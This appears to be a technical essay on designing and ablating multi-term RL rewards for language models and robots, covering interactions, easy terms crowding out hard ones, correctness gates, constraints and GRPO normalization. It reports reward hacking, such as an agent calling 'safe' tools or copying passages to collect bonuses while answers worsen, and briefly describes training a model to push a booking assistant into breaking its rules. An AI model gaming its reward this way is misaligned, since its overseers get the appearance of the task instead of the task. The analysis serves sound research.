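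Rewards can violate that assumption badly. Suppose a policy succeeds every time with all five terms and never with fewer. In the half-fraction above, the estimated interaction for each pair is 25 points, twice its average of 12.5 over all combinations. The other half contains only combinations with an even number of terms, so it excludes the full reward. A team that chose it would see 16 failures and conclude that no term does anything. A team that plans to use the full reward should at least pick the half that includes it.

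A quarter-fraction, with eight conditions, is no good for this purpose, since it mixes the effects of single terms with interactions between pairs.

Even a full factorial reports each interaction as an average over every setting of the other terms, including sparse rewards that nobody would deploy. A team that mainly cares about the full reward can measure the interaction there instead. If it already has leave-one-out runs and suspects one pair, it needs only one more condition, with both terms removed:

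$$I = J(\text{full}) - J(\text{without } A) - J(\text{without } B) + J(\text{without both})$$

That is five extra runs per suspected pair.

### Four conditions on tool use

*TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions by chaining calls to software tools, where one call often needs the output of another. Its reward has four terms: up to 1 point for a correctly formatted answer, up to 3 for calls that match the tools' specifications (the schema), 1 if all calls run without error, and 5 for a correct final answer. *TIER* then scales the total to between 0 and 1.

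The ablation keeps the format and answer terms in every condition and switches the schema and execution terms on and off, which gives the four conditions the formula needs. The paper doesn't calculate I, but readers can do so from its accuracy figures, which are in percent.

| Calls needed | Neither | Execution only | Schema only | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.38 | 87.29 | 95.21 | 99.38 | +11.26 |
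| 2 | 1.25 | 12.63 | 14.74 | 97.89 | +71.77 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 20.00 | 100.00 | +76.66 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 2.22 | 22.22 | 93.33 | +68.89 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 90.00 | +90.00 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 90.00 | +90.00 |
| All questions | 66.15 | 63.58 | 71.28 | 98.57 | +29.86 |

If the two effects had been additive, the full reward would have scored about 69% overall, but it scored 98.57%. Combining the effects on the odds scale also gives about 69%, so the interaction doesn't come from a ceiling or a floor.

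An add-one test would have rejected the execution term because it lowered overall accuracy by 2.57 points when the schema term was absent. It raised accuracy by 27.29 points when the schema term was present. Kulkarni and colleagues read the training logs and found that, without the schema term, the model learned to send most questions to a few "safe" tools that nearly always ran, which earned the execution reward but gave wrong answers.

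The paper reports no repeated seeds for the ablation, so it gives no direct measure of noise. Kulkarni's team also trained with the full reward under two other algorithms, and all three versions scored above 93% overall, which gives some indirect reassurance about the full reward. They did not repeat the partial rewards in this way. The deepest questions also give less evidence than the table suggests. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 480 one-call questions but only ten five-call and ten six-call questions, so a score of 90% on either of those small groups would mean nine correct answers.

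One of those other runs also shows the risk of stopping too early. Under standard GRPO, the full reward stayed at about 0.72 to 0.75 from step 100 to step 350 and then rose sharply after step 400, so an ablation that stopped at step 350 would have made it look much weaker. The partial rewards had leveled off by the end of their runs, but only a long enough run can distinguish a term that slows learning from one that prevents it.

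Because the format and answer terms were on in every condition, the design can't identify any interaction that involves them. The schema term also has three parts (tool names, parameters and data types) that were switched on and off together, so the ablation can't show whether all three are necessary. These four conditions don't fully support the paper's conclusion that *all* components are necessary.

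One training run in the study took about 40 GPU-hours. At that rate, testing five terms with five seeds per configuration takes 1,200 GPU-hours for leave-one-out, 3,200 for a half-fraction and 6,400 for every combination. Kulkarni's team used roughly 4,000 GPU-hours on well over 100 training runs, so the half-fraction is within reach of an academic project.

### A removal that helps one benchmark and hurts another

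In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) ran a leave-one-out ablation on a five-term reward. They trained Qwen3-4B to carry out tasks with tools such as calendars and banking software, and tested it on three benchmarks. BFCL Multi-Turn tests sequences of function calls, τ²-bench tests conversations with a simulated customer, and T-Eval tests individual tool-use skills such as planning.

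| Reward | Weight of removed term | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | – | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No validity (do the calls run?) | 0.5 | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| No coverage (are the required steps there, in order?) | 0.5 | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| No efficiency penalty (for excess calls) | 0.15 | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| No tool-name bonus | 0.2 | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
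| No argument matching | 0.1 | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |

Removing the argument term raised the BFCL score by 1.6 points and lowered the τ²-bench score by about 4. Removing the validity term lowered the BFCL score by 5.2 points and raised the τ²-bench score by 2.1. Whether either term helps therefore depends on which benchmark is closer to the task objective. A team should decide which benchmark that is before looking at the results, because afterward it can justify almost any choice.

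But these changes may be mostly noise. The paper reports no repeated seeds. In a separate check, the researchers replaced the model that generated their training data, and the BFCL score of Qwen3-4B fell by 6.4 points, which they describe as "within noise". Every BFCL change in the table is smaller than that. The replacement changed the data as well as the random choices, so 6.4 points may overstate the noise between seeds. Still, the 2.4-point drop isn't good evidence that coverage matters if a 6.4-point drop is noise.

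That small drop for coverage is odd, because coverage is tied for the highest weight. Redundancy could explain it. Coverage rewards a call only if it has the right tool name and argument names, the tool-name bonus rewards the right name again, and the argument term builds on the same matches. Without coverage, the model may still learn much of the same behavior from the other two terms. Leave-one-out can't confirm this, because it never removes two terms together.

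Removing one term at a time also can't test the main reason for the efficiency penalty. Abdelaziz and colleagues added the penalty because coverage encourages a model to make extra calls that might match more of the required steps. If that's right, the penalty should help much more when coverage is present. On BFCL, removing coverage lowered the score by 2.4 points and removing the penalty lowered it by 4.0, so removing both should give 22.6 if the terms don't interact. A score clearly above 22.6 would support the explanation, but nobody ran that condition.

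Another condition the researchers ran shows why changing a term is different from removing it. The penalty normally begins only after a model exceeds a budget that includes some slack. For example, a task that needs four calls has a budget of six. In this condition, the researchers removed the slack, so the budget was four. This raises the weighted penalty for a model that makes eight calls from 0.025 to 0.075.

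| Efficiency penalty | Weighted penalty for 8 calls on a 4-call task | BFCL Multi-Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0 | 25.0 |
| With slack | 0.025 | 29.0 |
| Without slack | 0.075 | 22.4 |

If these differences are real, the penalty improves results at one strength but, at a greater strength, makes them worse than they would be without it. A removal test would miss this because it compares only the first two rows. The paper's summary confuses the two tests by attributing a drop of about 9 points across the three benchmarks to removing the penalty. Removal lowered scores by 5.7 points, and the drop of about 9 came from the variant without slack.

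### What removal does to the other terms

Removing a term also changes the size of the total reward. Suppose a reward contains two identical terms, and training includes a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient. A good rollout gets 1 from each term and a bad one gets 0, so the gap between their total rewards is 2. Deleting one copy removes no information but halves the gap, so the reward is weaker relative to the KL penalty and the policy moves less from its starting point. In an ablation, this would appear as a drop in performance caused by removing the term, but doubling the weight of the remaining copy would eliminate the drop.

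GRPO's group normalization removes that problem because it divides by the spread of the rewards. But if the removed term supplied most of the spread, normalization creates a different problem by scaling the small remaining terms up to the same spread.

This probably matters in *I²C-GRPO* (Zloof, Shuster and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Qwen3-4B agent to investigate alerts about denial-of-service attacks, where a network is flooded with traffic. The agent asks questions about the evidence and then decides whether an alert is malicious. Its main reward, between 0 and 1, depends on how many items on a ranked checklist of useful findings are matched by its reasoning and question. It also earns a bonus of 0.2 for asking a question and 0.05 for correct format.

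The researchers trained each version with three seeds and tested it on 1,400 alerts from a different network. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught (recall) with the share of flagged alerts that are attacks (precision).

| Reward | F1 | Recall | Precision | Average steps per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.869 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 3.70 |
| No question bonus | 0.769 | 0.875 | 0.686 | 3.10 |
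| No checklist reward | 0.308 | 0.500 | 0.222 | 4.47 |
| Before training | 0.236 | 0.455 | 0.159 | 1.97 |

Without the checklist reward, the agent asked more questions and did worse than a rule that flags every alert, which has an F1 of 0.444. Removing the checklist reward may also have more than tripled the push toward asking questions, which would help explain the increase. Suppose half of the sampled actions ask a question, and the checklist scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and are unrelated to whether an action asks one. The 0.2 bonus for asking then adds about 0.6 standard deviations of advantage under the full reward, and 2 without the checklist scores.

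Zloof and colleagues argue that this collapse shows only that the agent needs some reward that distinguishes better steps from worse ones, not that this checklist's content is what matters. Other runs test the content more directly. Shuffling the checklist's order at each training step, while keeping the items and the set of weights, gave an F1 of 0.795, and reversing the order gave 0.749. The ranking therefore accounts for about 0.07 of the full score, much less than the 0.56 lost in the collapse.

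The design lacks a run with neither the checklist reward nor the question bonus, so it can't identify their interaction. From the other three conditions, the interaction I equals the missing score minus 0.208. The untrained model, which scored 0.236, can't replace the missing run because it had no training on format. If an agent trained on format alone also scored 0.236, the interaction would be close to zero, and the effects of the two terms would add up. The format bonus was on in every trained version, so its interactions are unknown too.

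This is the only one of these ablations that repeated training with different seeds, and the variation between seeds affects how some of the results should be read. The loss from removing the question bonus is 0.100, about six times its standard error. The researchers also compared a steeper weighting of the checklist (F1 0.869) with a gentler one (0.840), and report that the evidence supports this difference on the new network. They calculated their interval by resampling the alerts, which captures uncertainty about the test set but not about training. The spread between seeds gives the difference a standard error of about 0.015. With three seeds per version, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.01 to 0.07, which is too wide to show that the steeper weighting is better, though it may well be.

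A reward term is harder to remove cleanly when another term depends on it. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scales the reward for an agent's planning by the quality of its final answer. Setting the answer score to zero therefore removes the planning reward too. The planning reward remains if the score is still computed and only its weight in the total reward is set to zero. Either version might appear in an ablation table as "no answer reward".

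### Changing a weight instead

For most decisions about a reward, the team wants to know whether the weights are about right, and removing a term is a crude way to find out. A weight-sensitivity test keeps the term and changes its weight, often to half and then double the chosen value. If performance barely changes, the exact weight probably doesn't matter much, but the test doesn't measure the effect of removing the term. A safety penalty could work equally well at half and double its weight and still be essential.

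Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *PROBE*, training a model to act as a customer of a flight-booking assistant and lead it into breaking its own rules. The reward combines terms for new rule violations, progress toward useful parts of the booking system, novelty, and plausibility, which keeps the messages realistic. The main measure is coverage, the share of 20 rules that the assistant breaks at least once in 50 test conversations. With GRPO, halving or doubling the plausibility weight changed coverage by at most one rule.

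This result is weak evidence of robustness because coverage could hardly have moved much. Coverage changes in steps of 5 points, and the paper treats a difference of one rule as a tie unless other evidence supports it. The assistant also seldom got as far as a booking. In the GRPO evaluation, 461 of the 470 searches, holds and bookings were searches, so most rules about bookings were out of reach at any weight. The plausibility term is meant to keep the messages realistic, not to increase coverage, so the natural test is whether halving its weight makes them less realistic.

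Coverage alone can miss large differences in violations. One version of the reward led to 1,914 violations per 100 conversations at 55% coverage, and the final version led to 1,176 at 60%. The final version changed several things at once, including the test for invented claims, the scenarios and a rule for stopping loops, so the drop in violations can't be attributed to any one of them. The uncertainty estimates come from repeated tests of one trained policy per method, so they exclude variation between training seeds.

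Mishra and colleagues changed the plausibility weight by itself, which means the test can't identify its interactions with the other weights. Halving it might be harmless at the current violation weight and harmful if that weight were doubled. The four-condition design works here as well, with "half" and "double" in place of "off" and "on":

$$I = J(\text{double, double}) - J(\text{double, half}) - J(\text{half, double}) + J(\text{half, half})$$

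This design keeps both terms active in every run, so group normalization of the total reward scales up the other terms less than it would if a term were removed. Under this normalization, the "double, double" and "half, half" conditions still differ if other terms, such as the task reward, keep fixed weights. If the two terms are the whole reward, those conditions are the same apart from random variation, and the team should hold one weight fixed and vary the other.

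## When one term is easier to earn than another

Two reward terms with the same weight can affect learning very differently, because the policy can earn one almost immediately and the other only after long training. At first, the policy learns mostly from the easy term, and sometimes it never learns to earn the hard one.

### Why the easy term comes first

A learner can improve on a term only by comparing rollouts that score differently on it. Suppose a language model gets 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for a short one, and GRPO samples 16 answers to each question. Before training, half of the answers are short but only one in a hundred is correct. Nearly every group contains both short and long answers, so nearly every update pushes the model toward shorter answers. Only about 15% of groups contain a correct answer, so the model can learn about correctness from far fewer of them.

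Rewarding brevity does no harm if short answers are just as accurate as long ones. But if hard questions need long answers, the model becomes less accurate as it learns to be brief, and the brevity term, which is easier to earn, *crowds out* the accuracy term.

Lowering the weight of the easy term may not help much. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a short answer earns w, and on a hard question the model is right 10% of the time when it answers briefly and 40% of the time when it writes at length. Short answers then earn 0.10 + w on average and long ones earn 0.40, so short answers earn more whenever w is above 0.30. Cutting w from 1 to 0.5 narrows the gap, but short answers still earn more.

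If only correct answers can earn the length point, short answers average 0.10 × (1 + w) and win only if w exceeds 3. The table gives the weight above which short answers win for three made-up questions.

| Question | Accuracy, short | Accuracy, long | Short wins above, plain | Short wins above, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 40% | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| Medium | 30% | 48% | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Easy | 90% | 94% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

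### Correctness against length

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested two reward terms, one easier to earn than the other, on competition-level mathematics problems. GDPO is their variant of GRPO that normalizes each reward term separately before adding them. They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for 500 steps. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned another.

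With both algorithms, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached nearly the maximum length score within about 100 steps. Its correctness score fell over the same period and only later began to recover.

The researchers then varied the length weight on DeepSeek-R1-7B while keeping the correctness weight at 1. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long responses on AIME 2024 by at most 1.3 points, and the step from 0.75 to 0.5 did not consistently raise it. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. The hard question in the table above follows the same pattern, since its threshold of 0.30 lies between 0.5 and 0.25.

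Next they gated the length point, so that only correct responses could earn it. Correctness then fell only slightly early on. Each cell in the table below gives the result with the plain length reward and then with the gated one, both at a weight of 1.

| Benchmark | GRPO, accuracy | GRPO, over 4,000 tokens | GDPO, accuracy | GDPO, over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 50.2% → 53.3% | 2.1% → 29.2% | 53.1% → 57.7% | 0.2% → 12.3% |
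| AMC | 83.8% → 82.9% | 0.6% → 8.6% | 84.0% → 85.9% | 0.3% → 3.8% |
| Olympiad | 60.2% → 59.1% | 1.1% → 10.3% | 59.7% → 60.8% | 0.4% → 6.2% |
| Minerva | 53.2% → 53.2% | 0.2% → 2.5% | 53.8% → 53.4% | 0.1% → 1.0% |
| MATH | 94.1% → 93.2% | 0.5% → 2.7% | 93.9% → 93.9% | 0.1% → 1.4% |

Gating made over-long responses more common in all ten comparisons. Accuracy rose on three of the five benchmarks with GDPO, but with GRPO it rose only on AIME and fell on three others.

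Before training, the model scored 55.4% on AIME and went over the limit in 85.6% of its responses. The plain length reward therefore lowered accuracy on AIME, the hardest benchmark, under both algorithms, and only the gated reward with GDPO raised it. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and the tables don't show how much results varied between training runs, so a gain of three to five points could be partly luck. The changes in length are much less likely to be due to chance.

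The extra length appeared mostly where the made-up questions suggest it should. Over-long responses became far more common on AIME, where extra thinking probably helps most, but stayed rare on MATH. The gated weight also made length easier to control. As Liu and colleagues lowered the weight from 1 to 0.25, the share of over-long responses rose steadily, presumably because more questions like the medium one passed their thresholds.

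### When doing nothing scores best

A penalty is often the easiest term to satisfy, because a policy can avoid it by not acting. Suppose a robot earns 10 for completing a task and loses 2 for effort each time it tries. An untrained robot succeeds in 5% of its tries, so trying averages 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, while standing still scores 0. The robot learns to stop trying before it has learned the task. A skilled robot that succeeds 90% of the time would average 7, so the reward correctly ranks skilled behavior above standing still. Comparing the rewards for recordings of skilled and idle robots would not reveal the problem.

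Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025) saw this in simulated control tasks in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*. They added a penalty for large actions to 15 standard tasks and trained policies with two common algorithms, SAC and TD3. On some tasks, such as spinning an object with a finger or making a simulated body run, policies trained on the full reward failed to learn the task at all and earned most of their reward from the added term. The penalty did little harm on pole balancing, where small movements also work best.

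The same team made two choices to address this problem when designing a reward for a mobile robot. They left out a collision penalty because, in their tests, it mainly discouraged exploration and did not lead to better final policies. They also scaled each behavior term from −1 to 1 instead of −1 to 0, so that the robot would not learn to crash immediately.

### Two terms for one outcome

Overlap between terms makes crowding out worse. In the driving example, counting car damage twice distorted how the reward ranked finished drives. Double counting can also lead an easy term to outweigh a hard one. On the hard question from earlier, a length weight of 0.25 leaves long answers ahead, 0.40 to 0.35. Another engineer then adds 0.25 for staying within a computing budget, which in practice also rewards short answers. Short answers now average 0.60 and win, just as looping won once the vehicle had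 both bonuses.

In general, if both terms contain a shared part s, so that $r_1 = s + u$ and $r_2 = s + v$, their weighted sum is

$$w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 = (w_1 + w_2)\,s + w_1 u + w_2 v$$

If two reward terms partly measure the same thing, the shared part gets both weights. A high correlation between the terms on recorded rollouts suggests this overlap, but a low correlation is weaker evidence against it, because the terms can become correlated during training. For example, length and computation used might be unrelated at first if the model wastes computation in several ways, then become almost identical once extra length is the only waste left.

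### A search agent with five terms

Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a case that combines easy bonuses, easy penalties and overlap. The book is one practitioner's self-published record of training models on a handful of GPUs, and nobody seems to have repeated the runs. It is useful here because Verma is unusually open about failures, but some of the conclusions go further than the evidence.

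Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

- F1, which measures how well the words of the answer match those of the correct one, from 0 to 1
- a grounding bonus for answers whose words appear in the retrieved passages
- a cost penalty for each search
- a redundancy penalty for repeating a similar search
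- a penalty for malformed search commands

The terms overlap. A repeated search incurs both the cost and redundancy penalties, and a correct answer taken from a passage earns both the F1 and grounding rewards. More importantly, the model could earn full reward on every term except F1 without answering correctly.

Around step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones about 26.8% of the time. By step 1,000, that rate had dropped to about 19.9%, although the training score had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding score was about 88%. Near step 1,302, the run collapsed, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again near step 1,416.

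Verma writes that the model learned to "search a lot", but the book's own table shows about one search per question at step 1,000. One search fits the reward better than many because it supplies a passage to copy from, which earns the grounding bonus, and incurs the smallest penalty a search can.

Verma concludes that the fault was in the reward's structure and that changing the weights would only move it, which seems too strong. Suppose a habit of copying raises the grounding score by 0.28 and lowers F1 by 0.07. If F1 has a weight of 1, the habit raises the total reward only when grounding has a weight above 0.25. With a smaller weight, copying would lower the total, though the model might find another habit that raises it. The second collapse does show that the length limit was not the cause, but the cause could still be something other than the reward, such as the learning algorithm.

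The fall in exact match is also less certain than it looks. Verma reports that two later tests of one version of the agent, each with 500 questions per benchmark, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not been able to reconcile these results, which differ by more than the 6.9-point fall. The fall may well be real, because scores from two checkpoints on the same test are easier to compare than scores from two different tests, but its size is doubtful.

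### What a correctness gate does

Verma replaced the sum with

$$R = F_1 + g \times (\text{grounding bonus} - \text{penalties}), \qquad g = F_1 \times \text{sigmoid}(F_1)$$

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For an answer with an F1 of 0.5, the sigmoid is 0.622 and the gate is 0.311, so the other terms count for about 31% of their usual value. At an F1 of 0.1 the gate is 0.052, and for a perfect answer it is 0.731.

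The sigmoid makes little difference. It only rises from 0.5 to 0.731 as F1 goes from 0 to 1, so the gate is close to a straight line, and 0.7 × F1 would do almost the same job. GRPO never differentiates the reward, since it uses only the number that each finished rollout receives. Keeping the reward differentiable, which is one reason Verma prefers a smooth gate, therefore doesn't help. A smooth gate does give partial credit, so a nearly right answer can still earn something for being grounded.

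To see the effect, suppose grounding is worth 0.3, each search costs 0.05, and each repeated search costs another 0.1 (made-up weights).

| Rollout | Linear reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, copied from a passage, 1 search | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| Right, copied from a passage, 4 searches with 3 repeats | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Wrong, copied from a passage, 1 search | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong, guessed without searching | 0 | 0 |
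| Wrong, not in any passage, 4 searches with 3 repeats | −0.50 | 0 |

The gate removes the 0.25 that a wrong answer could earn by copying, as intended, but it also removes the penalties for wrong answers. The gate is 0 when F1 = 0 and multiplies the whole bracket, so a wrong answer after four wasteful searches scores the same as a wrong answer after one. On questions that the model cannot answer, nothing discourages it from searching until it runs out of turns. Liu and colleagues' gated length reward has the same gap, because a wrong answer scores 0 at any length. Some of the extra over-long responses in their results may have been wrong, but their tables don't separate wrong responses from correct ones.

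With this gate, large penalties can make a right answer score lower than a completely wrong one, which always scores 0. This happens once the penalties on the right answer exceed its bonus by more than about 1.37. If they exceed it by 1.5, for example, the right answer scores 1 − 0.731 × 1.5 = −0.10. Under the linear reward, a right answer always scores exactly 1 more than a wrong one with the same behavior.

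One remedy is to gate only the bonuses and apply the penalties to every rollout. This again penalizes wasteful wrong answers, but it also penalizes every good-faith search that fails. A model that is nearly always wrong would then earn the most reward by guessing without searching, which is the same problem as with the idle robot. Starting the penalties only after a reasonable number of searches would reduce this problem.

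The gate also requires the model to succeed some of the time. If all 16 answers in a group have an F1 of 0, as in most groups when success is rare, all 16 rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. The linear reward would at least have taught it to write valid search commands. Verma acknowledges this limit and suggests training the model on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

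### The ablation that complicates the story

Verma planned seven ablations. Four reached a result, and three did not finish. (Clip-Cov is a change to the learning algorithm that stops the policy from settling too early on a few choices.)

| Change | How far it got | Result as Verma reports it |
|---|---|---|
| F1 alone | Stopped near step 600 | Collapsed, with far too many searches |
| Linear sum, no gate | Finished | "Survives", but worse and declining |
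| Constant gate | Finished | Worst of these first four |
| No Clip-Cov | Finished | Survived, but erratic |
| No grounding | Out of memory near step 618 | Grounding appears essential |
| No cost penalty | Paused near step 250 | None yet |
| No redundancy penalty | Not started | None yet |

The second row is hard to reconcile with the account of the collapse, because if the linear reward's structure caused the first run to collapse, it should have done the same here. In interpreting the ablations, Verma makes a milder claim than in the earlier chapters, crediting the gate with better learning rather than with preventing collapse. Clip-Cov may explain the difference between the runs. It was probably on in the ungated ablation, since switching it off is a separate row. If the original linear run lacked it, the change of algorithm may have prevented the collapse, and the gate would have had the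 smaller effect of stopping the decline.

If the constant gate applies the same multiplier to every rollout, its reward is just the linear sum with different weights on four terms. Yet Verma ranks it below the ungated run. Either the weights matter a good deal, which contradicts the claim that the structure alone was at fault, or runs with similar rewards vary a lot by chance. The ablation table includes no repeated seeds that could settle this.

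Verma also attributes the excessive searching in the F1-only run to the missing cost penalty. But that run removed all four other terms at once, and Verma paused the ablation that would isolate the cost penalty. So the completed runs support using some additional terms and suggest that gating helps, but they can't show which of the four terms the agent needs.

### Setting a target instead of a weight

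A constraint deals with crowding out by limiting how much of a term the policy has any reason to earn. The team picks a target θ for each constrained term, and the algorithm adjusts the weights during training:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \ge 0} \; J_0(\pi) + \sum_i \mu_i \big(J_i(\pi) - \theta_i\big)$$

Here $J_0$ is the average return from the main reward, $J_i$ is the average return from term i, and $\mu_i$ is that term's adjustable weight. The weight rises while the term's average return is below its target and falls toward zero once the return is above it. If the target for the math model were 95% of responses within the length limit, the length term would lose its influence soon after step 100, and correctness would drive most of the learning from then on.

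In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested this by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward term, METEOR, measured how closely the wording of the model's reply matched a reference reply. The other checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They judged the results by an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety, which stood in for human ratings.

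In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, training on either of two reward terms alone raised the evaluation score for a while and then lowered it, even as the term kept rising. The paper calls the turning point a *proxy point*, because past it the term no longer serves as a proxy for quality. A surface fitted to the evaluation score as a function of both terms peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points.

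Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift to correlation between the terms. That is plausible, since both terms compare the same reply with the same reference, but no experiment varied the correlation while holding the rest fixed. There is stronger evidence for the practical finding that training worked better with targets from the joint surface than with targets from the separate runs. A safe limit measured for one term alone may therefore be wrong once a team adds the other.

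The best two versions made staying close to the original model the main reward and treated the two terms as constraints. Both beat PPO with fixed weights over five seeds, after the same number of preliminary tuning runs. The constrained method was also more stable when training ran three times as long. But the targets had to be about right. Setting them 10% too low sped up early progress but lowered the final score, while at 10% too high the model kept optimizing both terms past the point where they were useful.

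Finding the targets requires measuring the true objective at least occasionally during training. Moskovitz and colleagues list this as a weakness and say that the approach needs tests with more than two terms. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reused the method, but with a single learned reward model, so it adds no evidence about combining terms. The underlying problem has persisted since 2023. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, lists aggressive optimization of an imperfect reward as a cause of declining true quality.

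Constraints avoid one of the gate's faults because they apply to averages over all rollouts, so wasteful failures count toward a limit on waste. But each constraint needs a sensible threshold. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, point out that quantities such as energy use and smoothness often have no natural threshold, and that designers want movement to use as little energy and be as smooth as the task allows.

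### Adding the penalties later

Their alternative is a *reward curriculum*, which trains on the task terms first and adds the behavior terms later. In the 2026 version, the switch comes when the task reward levels off, and the weight on the behavior terms then rises to its final value over 200,000 steps. The algorithm stores the task and behavior rewards separately for each past step, so it can rescore old experience whenever the weight changes. PPO and GRPO learn from fresh rollouts, so they can't reuse old experience this way, but a team using them can still introduce terms in stages.

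The full reward in these experiments was

$$r = (1 - w)\,r_{\text{task}} + w\,r_{\text{behavior}}$$

Four simulated manipulation tasks included penalties for things like jerky movement and effort. At w = 0.25, the average success rate on these tasks was 62.1% when training used the full reward from the start and 97.6% with the curriculum. For the mobile robot, the curriculum raised success from 52.4% to 65.8%, averaged over three weights. Each setting had three seeds.

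At w = 0.75, the manipulation tasks ended near 0% success with or without the curriculum. The ratio of behavior to task reward at this weight is nine times what it is at 0.25. The curriculum probably failed because it changes the order of training but not the final reward. If standing still earns more under the final reward, a policy that has learned the task can unlearn it in the second stage.

The curriculum also can't help if the policy is unable to learn from the task terms alone. In the 2025 experiments where this happened, adding the other terms later made no difference. The exact timing of the switch mattered little, provided the first stage was long enough. Switching at 250,000 steps did worse than switching later but still beat using the full reward from the start.

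The evidence from other teams is mixed. Both papers by Freitag and colleagues cite earlier robotics work that succeeded by gradually raising the weights of secondary terms. They also cite a study of automated trucks, by a group that included one of their authors, in which a three-stage curriculum was largely ineffective. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) describes a more flexible design in which a second learning agent, the teacher, sets the weights of the secondary terms throughout training. The curriculum experiments compared staging only with using the full reward from the start, so they can't show whether staging would beat a gate or a constraint.

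The robot that earned 10 for success and lost 2 for effort shows how the three methods differ. Standing still scores 0 in every row except during the constraint's early phase, when falling short of the target raises the value of success.

| Method | Average for trying, at 5% success | Average for trying, at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | −1.5 | 7 |
| Effort penalty only on successful tries | 0.4 | 7.2 |
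| Effort penalty added later | 0.5 | 7 once the penalty applies |
| Least effort with at least 80% success | Above 0 once the weight on success passes 4 | Weight on success falls until the rate nears 80% |

All three methods get the robot to keep trying. The gate does so by not penalizing failed tries, which is a poor choice if failures do real harm, such as when the robot can break something. The constraint needs a target that the robot can reach, because otherwise the weight on success keeps rising until effort hardly affects the total reward.

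Before choosing between staging the terms and changing the reward, a team can test whether the full reward itself is at fault or only the way training introduces it. The team takes a policy that already does the task, perhaps from a task-only run, and continues training it on the full reward. If the policy keeps succeeding while its effort falls, the full reward is sound and staging will probably work. If the policy gradually stops attempting the task, the team has to change the weights or the form of the reward, because no schedule will fix the problem.

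## How reward normalization changes the effect of each term

A policy learns from advantages rather than directly from the total reward, and GRPO divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division changes how much each reward term counts, by an amount that differs from prompt to prompt.

When the reward is a weighted sum, the advantage of rollout i splits into one part per term:

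$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k)}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is the group's mean on term k, and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is the standard deviation of the group's total rewards. The typical size of term k's part is $w_k \sigma_k / \sigma_{\text{total}}$, where $\sigma_k$ is the term's standard deviation in the group. This ratio is the term's *effective weight*.

Suppose a language model's reward adds a correctness score of 0 or 1 to a style score, both with a written weight of 1. On a question where half of the answers are right, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the style scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and are unrelated to correctness, the effective weights are about 0.995 and 0.0995, so correctness counts ten times as much as style. On a question where every answer is right, correctness doesn't vary, so style has an effective weight of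 1.

### Two terms and two rollouts

Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO, start from the smallest possible case: two rollouts and two terms that each score 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap doubles, but so does the standard deviation, and the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. A rollout that satisfies both terms gets no more credit than a rollout that satisfies one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1. The population version, used in the other examples here, gives −1 and 1.)

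GDPO normalizes each term within the group and then adds the results. When the totals are 0 and 1, only one term differs between the rollouts, so the advantages stay at ±0.71. When the totals are 0 and 2, both terms differ, so the advantages are ±1.41.

A group of four shows another difference.

| Answer | Correct | Format | Total | Advantage, total normalized | Advantage, terms normalized separately |
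|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO treats the first three answers alike because their totals are equal. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRLa* that, for scores that can take any value, a rollout's GRPO advantage depends only on the sum of its scores when the other rollouts are fixed. They normalized three image-caption rewards separately and report that this did better than ordinary GRPO.

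In the table, separate normalization favors the correct answer only because correctness was the rarer success. If the two columns were swapped, the well-formatted answer would get the larger advantage. The method gives more weight to whichever success is rarer in the group, which may not be the one the designers care about most.

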